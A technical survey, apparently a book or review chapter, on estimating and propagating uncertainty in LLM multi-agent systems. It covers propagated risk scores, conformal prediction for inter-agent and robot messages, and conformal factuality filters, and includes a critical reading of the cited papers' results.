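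The resulting scores are still often poor. Twelve of the 54 propagated scores have an AUROC below 0.60, and two are at chance level: Qwen3-4B with stated confidence in the sequential layout (0.501) and Gemma with sequence probability in the hierarchical one (0.498), both on GSM8K. Only four exceed 0.80, all on MedQA. If a model's local uncertainty scores contain almost no information about its errors, combining them doesn't add any.

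The abstract of *PropUQ-MAS* gives average relative gains of 6.10% in AUROC and 47.58% in PRR. These averages come from the decentralized layout and cover three of the four agents, leaving out the first because it receives no messages. The PRR figure is the average of 18 percentages, whose median is about 17%. Two of them are 361% and 177% because the PRR without propagation was close to 0 (0.045 and 0.049). In the case with the 361% gain, AUROC rose from 0.529 to 0.596.

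Many intermediate messages, such as a critique of a plan, have no answer that software can check, so the team had GPT-5.5 judge the critic's and refiner's outputs on 300 MedQA questions. People agreed with 92% of its verdicts in a sample of 50. AUROC rose from 0.752 to 0.787 for the critic and from 0.671 to 0.789 for the refiner. These may be the most useful results for a developer who wants to know which step to repeat.

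AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores. The team presents r as an error probability but doesn't test whether answers with a risk of 0.3 are wrong about 30% of the time, and the examples with shared sources show why the rate might differ. So the evidence supports using r to decide which messages to check first, but not promising how many wrong letters will go out under a rule such as "send the letter if the risk is below 0.1".

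### IE-Prop: learning what a right or wrong sender does to the receiver

The rule never gives a receiver a risk below its local risk, however good its senders are. It also raises the receiver's risk whenever a sender's risk goes up, unless acceptance is 0. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) objected to this in October. Its alternative, Interaction-Effect Propagation (IE-Prop), learns from labelled runs how each exchange between two agents changes the receiver's risk, with one effect when the sender is right and another when it is wrong.

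The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error. A log-odds of 0 is a risk of 50%, and negative values are lower risks. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts log-odds back into a probability. The formula is

rᵥ = σ(bᵥ + Σₚ [(1 − rₚ) δ⁰ₚᵥ + rₚ δ¹ₚᵥ])

where bᵥ is the local score of the receiver, δ⁰ is the effect of the exchange if the sender was right, and δ¹ is its effect if the sender was wrong. A small neural network computes both effects from an encoding of the question, the two agents' roles and their two outputs. Since the correctness of the sender is unknown, the formula weights the two effects by the sender's estimated risk.

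Suppose a receiver has a local score of −1.4, a risk of about 0.20, and the exchange has δ⁰ = −1 and δ¹ = 2. The two methods then give:

| Sender's risk | IE-Prop | PropUQ-MAS with u = 0.20 and a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

With IE-Prop, a reliable sender lowers the receiver's risk below its starting value. A negative δ¹ would represent a receiver that detected and corrected the sender's error.

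The formula averages log-odds rather than probabilities. In the second row, it gives 0.35, while an exact average of the probabilities would be 0.42. Ganguly and colleagues prove a limit on this gap, which widens when the sender's correctness is uncertain and strongly affects the receiver.

The experiments used four-agent systems of Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The main baseline, Receiver-Text, is a trained predictor given the question and the receiver's role, output and uncertainty score, but none of the incoming messages. On GSM8K and MedQA, IE-Prop had a higher AUROC for the final answer in 46 of 54 comparisons, with an average gain of about 0.05. In sequential systems, using the sender's full propagated risk instead of only its local risk added 0.024 to the AUROC.

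The comparison with PropUQ-MAS, which needs no training, is closer. It did better than the trained IE-Prop in 12 of the 54 cells. Nine of those were among the 18 cells for the 4B model, the largest tested, so the two methods came out ahead equally often with that model. For example, in the sequential layout on GSM8K with token entropy as the local score, PropUQ-MAS reached 0.783 and IE-Prop 0.723. IE-Prop's advantage is clearest with the small models, whose token probabilities sometimes ranked errors worse than chance. In the same setting with the 0.6B model, PropUQ-MAS got 0.395 and IE-Prop 0.671. A trained method can learn that low token entropy goes with errors in a particular system, while a fixed formula always treats low entropy as a sign of low error risk.

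IE-Prop must be trained on completed runs in which someone has labelled the agents' outputs as right or wrong, preferably from the same kind of task. When Ganguly and colleagues trained it on two benchmarks and tested it on a third, the difference from PropUQ-MAS was within the margin of error in seven of nine cases, and each method clearly won one of the other two. They designed and tested it for runs that have already finished. Each risk depends only on the receiver's output and what came before it, so a trained version could perhaps also score messages during a run, but they didn't try this.

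It is also doubtful that the two effects represent what their names suggest. Ganguly and colleagues replaced the estimated sender risks with the true labels, and then with reversed labels that marked right senders as wrong and wrong senders as right. The true labels gave better predictions in sequential systems, as expected, but the reversed labels did better in hierarchical ones. An extra training term that tied each effect to the kind of sender it was meant to represent fixed this but left AUROC almost unchanged. The model can evidently predict errors without separating their spread from their correction, so δ¹ alone is poor evidence of how an error spread.

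### Scores for a whole run

The idea of carrying uncertainty forward comes from work on single agents. SAUP (Zhao et al., 2025) combines the uncertainties of an agent's steps, weighting each step according to the situation. It learns the weights from labelled data. UProp, also from 2025, samples several runs and adds a term to each decision's uncertainty for how much the decision depends on earlier ones. Both are designed for a single sequence of steps, so they have no natural way to handle a summarizer that receives messages from three agents.

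Other methods give one score to the whole system. *Every Response Counts* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduced MATU, which runs the same task ten times. An embedding model converts every step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and MATU stacks these lists into a three-dimensional array of runs, agents and steps. It then tries to rebuild the array from a few shared patterns, which works well if the ten runs were similar. The uncertainty score is the difference between the rebuilt array and the original, which is large if the runs diverged.

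MATU had the highest AUROC in every comparison Chen and colleagues made across three agent systems, three models and three question benchmarks, but its scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.75. SAUP, applied to a single run, scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Like semantic entropy, MATU can miss an error that all ten runs repeat. It also takes ten times as much compute as a single run and doesn't identify which message caused the problem.

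*PropUQ-MAS* compares its method with MATU and UProp on MedQA, using Qwen3-8B in the sequential layout. PropUQ-MAS with sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.842 and took 1.3 seconds per question. MATU had an AUROC of 0.718 and took 41 seconds, and UProp had 0.650 and took 11 seconds. The paper used its own implementations of MATU and UProp because the official code was unavailable, so the differences in AUROC are less certain than the differences in time.

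Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, get a score for the whole system from a single run. The simplest version takes the log-probability of every response in every round and averages them, and a low average means high uncertainty. The full version adjusts each agent's confidence after it has read the others' answers:

new confidence = (1 − w) × previous confidence + w × confidence of the revised answer

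The weight w depends on how confident the other agents were. Suppose an agent's previous answer had a log-probability of −20, and the agent reads an answer from one other agent. If that answer had a log-probability of −10, w is 0.62 and the revised answer counts for more than the old value. If it had −40, w is 0.27 and the old value counts for more. The lower weight keeps an agent from gaining much confidence by reading a doubtful answer.

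Across five benchmarks and two debate-like systems, UMAS had an average AUROC of 0.749 with Llama 4 Scout and 0.740 with GPT-4o mini. The best methods that scored only the final answer averaged 0.630 and 0.649, respectively. Averaging over all responses accounted for about 0.07 of the gain, and adjusting for other agents' confidence added 0.05 with Llama 4 Scout and 0.03 with GPT-4o mini. These results support the main idea behind PropUQ-MAS, since earlier messages evidently contain information about the final error that the last agent's confidence leaves out.

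UMAS suits a developer who has to decide whether to trust a whole answer, but like MATU it can't identify which message to repeat. Li and colleagues also note that it can't detect a mistake that all agents share with high confidence, and that it assumes cooperating peers. If a critic is highly confident that an answer is wrong, the formula would still count that confidence as a reason to trust the update.

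### Whether errors grow or get corrected along a chain

All of these methods make assumptions about what happens to an error after it enters a chain. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this directly in *Hallucination Cascade*. In 500 runs on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, chains of two or three agents took turns revising an answer. After each step, the software split the answer into claims and scored them by comparing them with reference facts and by asking a language model to judge them. The resulting hallucination score runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), but it isn't the share of false claims.

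| Chain | Hallucination score, first → last agent | Factual accuracy, first → last agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 → 0.345 | 0.795 → 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 → 0.272 | 0.789 → 0.769 |

The reported averages imply that each position in the chain always had the same model: GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The average for all of LLaMA's answers, for instance, is identical to the average for the last position in the three-agent chains. Hallucination scores may therefore have fallen along the chain because later agents corrected more errors than they added, or because LLaMA's answers get low scores in any position. Running the same models in a different order would distinguish between the two explanations.

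Tracking individual claims is more informative. Jamshidi and colleagues matched each claim with the most similar one in the next agent's answer. They classed 54.6% of these transitions as corrections or reductions of a hallucination and 7.3% as amplifications. Another 15.2% were deletions or "overcorrections", in which the next agent distorted or needlessly removed a correct claim. These losses help explain how the hallucination score and factual accuracy could fall together. An agent can avoid false claims by leaving information out, for example by dropping the construction year from a letter instead of risking a wrong date.

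Singh and Pawar's experiment with inserted false facts had less favorable results for errors that change form. When agents revise the same kind of text several times, each agent has another chance to catch a false claim, whereas a calculation or a summary may hide it. The inspection letter is closer to the second case.

Under the PropUQ-MAS rule, risk can fall or rise as messages pass between agents. If the first message has a risk of 0.40 and every later agent has a local risk of 0.10, the risk falls to 0.17 and then 0.13 when the agents accept 20% of wrong messages. When they accept 90%, the risk rises to 0.42 and then 0.44.

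The rule has no separate term for errors a receiver makes after getting a correct message, so the receiver's local risk has to capture them. Ganguly and colleagues examined such errors in sequential MedQA runs, using only exchanges in which the sender had the right answer. Some receivers still answered wrongly. IE-Prop, which uses both agents' outputs, distinguished these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.68 for the smallest model, 0.72 for the middle one and 0.88 for the largest.

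## Calibrated answers and lists as messages: CommCP

PropUQ-MAS leaves the agents' messages unchanged and computes their risks separately. A sender can also use its uncertainty to decide what to put in a message. In *CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), robots that search a home together use conformal prediction to filter the objects they report to one another.

The experiments simulate two robots in photorealistic 3D models of homes. Each robot has three multiple-choice questions to answer, such as where someone left a cushion or whether the washing machine is on. Both know all six questions, so each can tell the other about useful things it sees. The benchmark has 420 questions in 70 homes, and the calibration data come from another 20 homes.

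### How an object gets into a message

Suppose robot 1 is looking for a red cushion while robot 2 explores another room.

1. Robot 2's vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, lists the objects in view with their colours.
2. For each object, a language model writes a short analysis of whether robot 1 should come over. It then picks one of four letters: A if the object may be the target, B if it is closely related and the target is probably nearby, C if it is not strongly related, and D if it is too common to be informative.
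3. The probability of the chosen letter is the object's confidence score. Robot 2 drops all objects with a C or D. It keeps an object with an A or B only if the score reaches a threshold that comes from the calibration data. A and B have separate thresholds.
4. The remaining objects go into a fixed sentence that names the related objects, the possible target and its position. If no object passes, robot 2 sends nothing.
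5. Robot 1 uses the message to update its map of places worth exploring. The value of a place is log(number of related objects + 10 × number of possible targets), unless robot 1's own estimate is higher.

Under this formula, one possible target has the same value as ten related objects. A single related object has a value of log 1 = 0, so a message that lists only one such object will have little or no effect on the route.

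The receiver doesn't see the confidence scores, so an object that barely passed the threshold looks the same as one with a score of 0.99. The threshold therefore has to provide all the protection. The receiver also can't tell from silence whether robot 2 saw nothing relevant or was unsure about what it saw.

### Success rates with and without calibration

With calibrated messages, the robots answered 68% of the questions correctly at a normalised time cost of 0.4. The better of two baselines without communication, in which robots explore by a fixed rule, reached 65% at a normalised time cost of 0.8. On average, the robots with calibrated messages finished in 445 seconds and those following the fixed rule in 594.

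Zhang and colleagues show the results without calibration only in a chart and describe them as similar to those of the weaker baseline, in which robots estimate for themselves where to look but don't communicate. Uncalibrated messages were evidently about as useful as no messages. In one example, a robot looking for a red bear cushion went to the wrong room because of uncalibrated messages.

Another test kept messages at their calibrated length but filled them with randomly chosen objects. This also did no better in the end than the weaker baseline, so the choice of objects matters. Neither test shows that conformal prediction is the best way to choose the objects, because Zhang and colleagues didn't try a hand-picked cut-off such as 0.8. The robots also send each other answers, which pass through a separate confidence check with a hand-set threshold. Removing these answers made the search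 slower, so part of the gain over silent robots comes from messages that conformal prediction doesn't calibrate.

### Coverage is different from relevance

Conformal prediction needs one right answer for each calibration case, but a room may contain several relevant objects. When it does, Zhang and colleagues treat the option with the highest model confidence as the right answer, a convention they take from a 2023 method for robots that ask people for help.

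*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024), a forerunner of CommCP, uses the same convention and explains it more fully. It presents S-ATLAS, a planner for teams of robots in which the robots choose their next actions in turn, each taking the earlier choices into account. A language model scores every available action, and conformal prediction keeps a set of them. If several actions are correct, the calibration uses the correct one that the model scores highest, and the guarantee covers only that action.

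CommCP's definition doesn't say that the highest-rated option must be correct. Taken literally, it would make the model's favourite the truth even when it was wrong, and coverage would then mean nothing more than that the message contains the model's favourite. The paper also mentions ground-truth labels, so Zhang and colleagues probably intended the same restriction as in S-ATLAS. But even then, coverage promises less than a reader might expect. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and robot 2 sees three objects:

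| Object | Relevant to the cushion? | Confidence | In the message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |
| Bathtub | No | 0.80 | Yes |
| Bed | Yes | 0.70 | No |

This message counts as covered because it contains the sofa, the highest-rated relevant object. But half of its objects are irrelevant, and it leaves out the bed. A system could have 95% coverage and still include an irrelevant object in every message.

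To keep irrelevant objects out of a message, a developer has to calibrate on irrelevant objects. Given the scores of 99 of them, the developer could set the threshold at the 95th smallest score and pass only objects that score higher. By the usual rank argument, a new irrelevant object would then pass at most 5% of the time. But a robot that sees 20 irrelevant objects would pass up to one on average, so guaranteeing that everything in the message is relevant requires calibration on whole messages. The same problem applies to the separate claims in a free-text message.

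The published threshold also appears to be at the wrong end of the confidence scores. For 95% coverage, about 95% of the right options must pass, so the threshold has to be near the bottom of those options' scores. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the 95% quantile of these scores and keep only options at or above it, which would exclude about 95% of the right ones. Their experiments use the 0.6 quantile for A and the 0.82 quantile for B, which, read literally, would let through about 40% and 18% of the right options. They also give the threshold itself as the lower bound on coverage, although it is a confidence score.

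A 95% guarantee therefore doesn't follow from the procedure as written. A strict filter may still help the robots by keeping doubtful objects out of their messages, which would fit the experimental results. But it has to be judged by those results, like any other tuned filter.

### What 20 calibration cases can support

Zhang and colleagues consider 20 homes enough for an error level of 5%, based on a rule of thumb that calls for about 1/0.05 = 20 cases. They don't state how many pairs of objects each home supplied. As an illustration, suppose each home provides one nonconformity score and the developer uses the standard procedure.

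The threshold's rank is ceil(21 × 0.95) = 20, so the threshold is the largest of the 20 scores, and a single odd or mislabelled case can determine it. Average coverage is 20/21, or about 95.2%, which satisfies the theorem.

For one fixed calibration set, coverage falls below 90% if all 20 scores happen to come from the lowest 90% of the population. The probability of this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The probability that coverage falls below the promised 95% is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The Beta law from the first section gives the following figures for larger sets:

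| Calibration cases at alpha = 0.05 | Threshold | Chance of realised coverage below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Largest score | 12% |
| 100 | 96th smallest | 2.4% |
| 200 | 191st smallest | 0.4% |

Taking ten pairs from each of the 20 homes would generally be worse than taking one from each of 200 homes. Pairs from the same home share its layout and furniture, so an unusual home would affect all ten of its scores.

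### Scoring short answers by repeated sampling

CommCP needs the probabilities of the answer letters, which is why Zhang and colleagues used a small open model, Llama-3-8B. With a closed model, a developer can estimate a score from repeated answers. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, did this for open-ended questions. As with semantic entropy, they sample several answers and group those with the same meaning. They then calculate an uncertainty U for each answer y:

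U(y) = 1 − ½ F(y) − ½ × (1/K) Σₖ S(y, k) F(k)

F is the share of samples with a given meaning, K is the number of different meanings, and S is the similarity between two answers according to a separate language model. The first term after the 1 rewards frequent answers, and the second rewards answers similar to other frequent answers.

Of the search agent's ten answers from earlier, six were 1978, three were 1987 and one was 1979. If the similarity is 1 between identical answers and 0.5 between different ones, the three years have uncertainties of 0.57, 0.74 and 0.86. For each calibration question, the nonconformity score is the uncertainty of the sampled answer that best matches the reference answer. The threshold is then computed from these scores in the usual way.

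In tests with seven models and four benchmarks, coverage ranged from 90.2% to 100% against a target of 90%, and the average set size ranged from 1.03 to 4.28 answers. An answer counted as correct if a similarity model scored it at least 0.7 against the reference. This could be a poor test for dates, because "built in 1978" and "built in 1979" are very similar sentences.

ConU's proof also assumes that at least one sampled answer is right. Wang and colleagues defend this by requiring it of every calibration question and then applying exchangeability to the new one. The argument is circular in practice, because a developer can discard calibration questions for which no sample was right but can't do the same with new questions, whose answers are still unknown. If the samples miss the right answer on 15% of new questions and the method covers 90% of the rest, overall coverage is 0.85 × 0.90,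 or about 77%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real applications need a way to check whether the right answer is among the samples.

### Certified levels, and answers the sender never sampled

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) uses a simpler score. The system answers each question ten times, and the score is the right answer's rank by frequency among the different answers. If the right answer is 1987 and it is the second most frequent, the score is 2. If the right answer never appears, the score is infinite. A threshold of 2 means each message contains the two most frequent answers.

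The main output is a "reliability level" for a given model and task:

reliability level = (calibration questions whose most frequent answer is right) / (n + 1)

For example, 474 right answers out of 500 give 474/501, or 94.6%. To calculate this level, a person only has to mark the most frequent answer to each question as right or wrong. The + 1 in the denominator makes the level slightly lower than ordinary accuracy.

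These are the results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025:

| Benchmark | Certified level | Most frequent answer right on new questions | Right answer in set (target 90%) | Right answer never sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 96.8% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 0.5% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 2.4% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 83.4% | 79.8% | 83.8% | 15.2% |
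| BigBench (film recommendations) | 75.4% | 76.8% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 69.9% | 64.6% | 70.7% | 26.8% |

Across all five models in the study, the certified levels ranged from 89.8% to 96.0% on GSM8K and from 66.5% to 83.4% on MMLU. (For GPT-4.1 on MMLU, the paper elsewhere gives a coverage of about 98% and doesn't explain the difference.)

Mouzouni presents the certified level as a lower bound on the accuracy of the most frequent answer, but it was higher than the accuracy on new questions by about 4 points on MMLU and about 5 on HumanEval. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance. The conformal theorem assumes that the user picks the error level before looking at the calibration scores, but Mouzouni calculates the level from those scores, so the certified level is better read as an estimate with ordinary sampling error. With the 50 spot checks that the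 paper suggests as a minimum, the standard error is about 4 points for a system that is right 90% of the time.

The prediction sets missed their 90% target on the last three benchmarks because the right answer was too often absent from the samples. The procedure must then return every possible answer, as with the search agent's missing years. In the experiments, the system returned only sampled answers, so the theorem no longer applied to these sets. On MMLU, where each question has four options, returning all four would have restored coverage but made the message useless.

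The threshold and the receiver work only with the answers on the list, so neither can recover an answer that the sender never sampled. Drawing more samples helps only if the sender occasionally gives the right answer, and an answer with a 1% probability per sample still has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 samples.

A developer can instead add "none of these" as a candidate. The 2023 method for robots that ask for help similarly includes an option for an unlisted action. If the search agent sends "1978, 1987 or neither", the set can be right even when both years are wrong, and the analyst has a reason to look for another source.

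### What a receiver can do with three answers

Suppose the analyst agent receives a 90% prediction set containing 1974, 1978 and 1979. The analyst doesn't need to know which year is right, because the building needs the inspection in every case. Acting only when all the answers in a set lead to the same conclusion preserves part of the guarantee. Assuming the analyst makes no error of its own, its conclusion can be wrong only if the set misses the right year, so it acts on a wrong conclusion for at most 10% of all questions. The error rate among the questions on which it acts may be higher. If the answers lead to the same conclusion on half of all questions and every miss falls in that half, up to 20% of the analyst's conclusions could be wrong.

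If the years are 1974, 1978 and 1987, the analyst has to find out whether the building dates from before 1980. It could check the land register or ask a person. In S-ATLAS, a robot with more than one action in its set first asks its teammates to plan again in a different order. If the set still has more than one action, a person chooses from it. Wang and colleagues prove that the team completes at least the chosen share of its missions if the robots carry out their plans without errors and the person chooses correctly. The proof needs the person because conformal prediction guarantees only that the right action is likely to be in the set.

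Picking only the most likely answer from a prediction set loses the coverage guarantee. In the ConU tests with Mistral-7B on medical exam questions, the prediction sets contained the correct answer for 90.7% of questions, but choosing the answer with the lowest uncertainty from each set gave an accuracy of only 43.9%. The sets still helped in choosing an answer, since the model's original accuracy was 38.7%.

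## Guarantees for the claims in a free-text message: conformal factuality

A prediction set works for a date or a robot's next action, but a free-text message makes several claims, and a single false one may mislead the receiver. Calibrating each claim separately isn't enough, because if each of five claims is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right in only 59% of messages. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore calibrates on whole texts. Its method, conformal factuality, deletes doubtful claims so that, with a chosen probability, every claim left in the text is right.

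### How the filter chooses which claims to delete

The developer needs past messages from the same agent on similar questions, with a label on every claim that marks it as right or wrong. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split each message into separate claims. Mohri and Hashimoto prompt GPT-4 to do this.
2. Give each claim a score that is higher when the claim is more likely to be right. One of their scores samples five more answers to the same question and counts how many support the claim.
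3. For each calibration message, find the lowest threshold at which all remaining claims are right. If the filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold, this is the score of the highest-scoring wrong claim. A message without wrong claims gets the lowest possible value.
4. Sort these n values and take the one at rank k = ceil((n + 1)(1 − alpha)), as in split conformal prediction. This is the threshold for new messages.
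5. Delete every claim in a new message that doesn't score above the threshold, and merge the remaining claims into a text.

Suppose a developer has labelled nine earlier messages from the search agent. Two contain no errors and get a value of 0. In the other seven, the highest-scoring wrong claims have scores of 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80. For an 80% guarantee the rank is 8 and the threshold is 0.60. For a 90% guarantee the rank is 9 and the threshold is 0.80. The search agent now sends the analyst a message with five claims:

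| Claim | True? | Score | Kept at 80% | Kept at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The building stands on Mill Road | Yes | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| It has four storeys | Yes | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |
| It dates from 1978 | No | 0.70 | Yes | No |
| It contains 12 flats | Yes | 0.55 | No | No |
| The owner replaced the roof in 2005 | No | 0.40 | No | No |

At the 80% level, the false date stays in the message, since the guarantee allows false claims in up to one message in five. At the 90% level, all the remaining claims are true, but the analyst learns nothing about the building's age.

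### Proof of the guarantee

Let T be the score of the highest-scoring wrong claim in the new message, and let q be the threshold. T is unknown because nobody has labelled the new message, but the proof requires only T's rank.

If the calibration messages and the new message are exchangeable, the rank argument for split conformal prediction applies to T as it did to the score of a correct answer. Therefore T ≤ q with probability at least 1 − alpha.

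If T ≤ q, every wrong claim in the message has a score of at most q, so the filter deletes it and all the remaining claims are right. This happens with probability at least 1 − alpha.

A message passes or fails as a whole in both the method and the proof, so the claims within it may depend on one another in any way. The guarantee is still marginal, as it is for prediction sets.

### Why the share of claims kept matters

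A message with no claims contains no false ones, so a filter that deletes every claim always satisfies the guarantee. The procedure does this when there are too few calibration messages.

This is like a prediction set that contains every possible answer. Mohri and Hashimoto derive their method from prediction sets by treating a text as the set of all more specific statements that would make it true. "The building dates from the twentieth century" corresponds to a larger set than "the building dates from 1978", and an empty text corresponds to the set of all statements.

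A developer therefore has to report how much of the text is kept. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) reports coverage and a retention ratio, which is the share of claims kept in each message, averaged over messages. In the five-claim example, retention is 60% at the 80% level and 40% at the 90% level.

The receiver also needs to know how often messages come out empty, because all the permitted errors may fall in the messages that still contain a claim:

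share of non-empty messages with a false claim ≤ alpha / share of messages that are non-empty

With a 95% guarantee and 20% of messages non-empty, up to one in four of those may contain a false claim.

### Results of the original experiments

Mohri and Hashimoto applied the filter to GPT-4's answers on three datasets: FActScore (short biographies), Natural Questions (real search queries) and MATH (competition problems). They took 50 questions from each and labelled the claims themselves, with Google searches, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. These are approximate results with the score based on repeated answers:

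| Dataset | Fully correct answers, unfiltered | Fully correct answers, filtered | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25% | 80% | About half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | About a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | About a tenth |

In one MATH example, GPT-4 had to add three powers of i and got one wrong. The filter deleted that step and the wrong total, which left a partial solution with one power still to work out. In another example, the filter deleted every claim in a biography of a Colombian high jumper, and the merging prompt then produced advice to use a search engine.

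With 25 questions for calibration and 25 for testing, the share of correct answers averaged close to the target across random splits, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a weaker guarantee that required only a chosen share of the remaining claims to be correct, such as 70% for biographies. This preserved few additional claims.

### Tests on search agents in 2026

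Filtering has kept a much smaller share of claims in more recent tests on models that retrieve documents. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered answers that Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini wrote after up to three rounds of retrieval. At the 95% level, 95.8% to 97.2% of answers contained no unsupported claim, compared with 56% to 76% before filtering. But only 4% to 31% of the claims remained, and only 10% to 51% of answers still contained any claim.

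In October, Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, repeated the test with an agent that decides for itself whether to search again, which is close to the search agent in our example. They used 60 questions from each of three benchmarks and split them 100 times into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. The results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna were:

| Benchmark | Target | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
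|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 81.4% |
| HotpotQA | 90% | 79.6% | 62.3% | 88.8% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% |
| Natural Questions | No filter | 100% | 100% | 65.3% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 84.5% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| TriviaQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 85.3% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 74.4% | 69.7% | 89.4% |
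| TriviaQA | 95% | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |

At the 90% target, the last column is below 90% on all three benchmarks, and the same is true for Llama 3.1 8B. These results are consistent with the theorem, which counts empty answers as successes.

The last column may even make the filter look better than it is. At the 95% target, the rank argument implies that about one answer in 31 still contains an unsupported claim. If only 17.2% of answers are non-empty, about 19% of the non-empty answers contain such a claim, compared with 11% in the table. The table's figure is lower because it gives each of the 100 splits equal weight, although the splits with a low threshold let through more answers and more errors.

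The small calibration sets cause some of the text loss. With 30 cases and alpha = 0.05, the threshold is the largest of the 30 values. On HotpotQA, raising the target from 92.5% to 95% moves the threshold from the second-largest value to the largest, and the share of non-empty answers falls from 67% to 36%.

The scores probably contribute too. Rehman and Yeh score a claim by multiplying each passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, and taking the highest product. Similarity mainly measures whether two texts are about the same thing. "The building dates from 1978" is very similar to a passage that gives the date as 1987, so a wrong date can get nearly the same score as the right one.

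*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to score claims. On biographies, a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did at least as well as language models that stated their confidence, and used less than a hundredth of the computation. On maths problems, stated confidence kept more of the true claims. Larger scoring models were not consistently better than small ones, so a developer can't rely on a bigger model to solve the retention problem.

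Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the calibration texts differ from the new ones. When they calibrated on GPT-4's texts from the original study and filtered texts by other models, the share of correct outputs could fall below the target. The drop was particularly large on maths problems. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with false ones that a language model judged plausible. Adding enough such claims to the calibration texts brought the share of correct outputs back to the target, but many more outputs were empty.

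### Guarantees that adapt to the question

A single threshold for all questions can lead to very different error rates for different kinds of questions. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, filtered biographies of people from Wikipedia and found that the error rate with a single threshold depended on how often people viewed the person's page. They instead make the threshold depend on the question's features and fit it by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average. If the features mark groups such as popular and obscure people, the guarantee holds within each group, even if the groups overlap. The filter then keeps more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

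Their second change lets the guaranteed probability vary with the kind of question. The developer first uses separate data to learn how low the probability must be for about 70% of the claims to survive. The filter then calibrates for that probability and reports it with the text. In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee would have required deleting almost the entire answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it.

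The reported probabilities are calibrated within groups. For example, among similar questions whose answers have a reported probability between 70% and 80%, the share of answers without a false claim matches the average reported probability. This guarantee depends on the separate learning step and would not hold if a developer simply lowered the target whenever a message came out empty.

On medical questions, the reported probabilities were between 50% and 85%, and the filter kept at least 70% of the claims in most answers. This may be more useful to a receiver than a fixed 90%. An analyst agent could use a full message with a reported probability of 63% to decide what to look up, then require a higher probability before the writer drafts a letter. This only works if the agent takes the number into account, and the experiments with confidence scores in prompts suggest that agents may not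 give it enough weight.

Cherian and colleagues also trained a weighted combination of four claim scores so that the filter would keep as many claims as possible. At a fixed 90% level, this raised average retention on the medical questions from 24% to 39%, so the filter still deleted most claims. The scores predicted errors in the biographies so poorly that the main experiments allowed up to three false claims per biography.

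### Keeping a conclusion only with its premises

Deleting claims one by one can break an argument. Suppose the analyst agent writes that the building was built in 1978, that the law covers buildings built before 1980, and that this building therefore needs an inspection. If the filter deletes only the date, the writer agent gets the conclusion without one of the facts it depends on.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, require more of the remaining text. Each claim must follow from the claims before it, together with the question and accepted background facts. Their method has four steps:

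1. A language model draws a graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that depend on it, much like an execution graph inside a single message.
2. Each claim gets a risk score. For a given limit, the filter keeps the claims whose risk is no higher than the limit, and then removes any claim that has lost a premise. Raising the limit step by step produces a series of longer and longer candidate texts.
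3. For each calibration text, the developer finds the lowest limit at which the candidate contains an error or an unsupported step.
4. The conformal quantile, here taken from the low end because the scores measure risk, sets the limit for new texts.

In the inspection example, suppose the date has a risk of 0.5, the law 0.1 and the conclusion 0.3. With a limit of 0.4, the method removes the date and the conclusion that depends on it, leaving only the statement about the law.

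The guarantee of at least 1 − alpha holds even if the graph is wrong, as long as people judge the candidate texts directly. A bad graph then only produces bad candidates, which fail in calibration and lower the limit. If the labels themselves rely on the graph, as some of those by Rubin-Toles and colleagues do, its errors can affect the guarantee. A simpler approach is to run the ordinary filter and then delete the orphaned claims, but this tends to exceed the target and remove more text than necessary.

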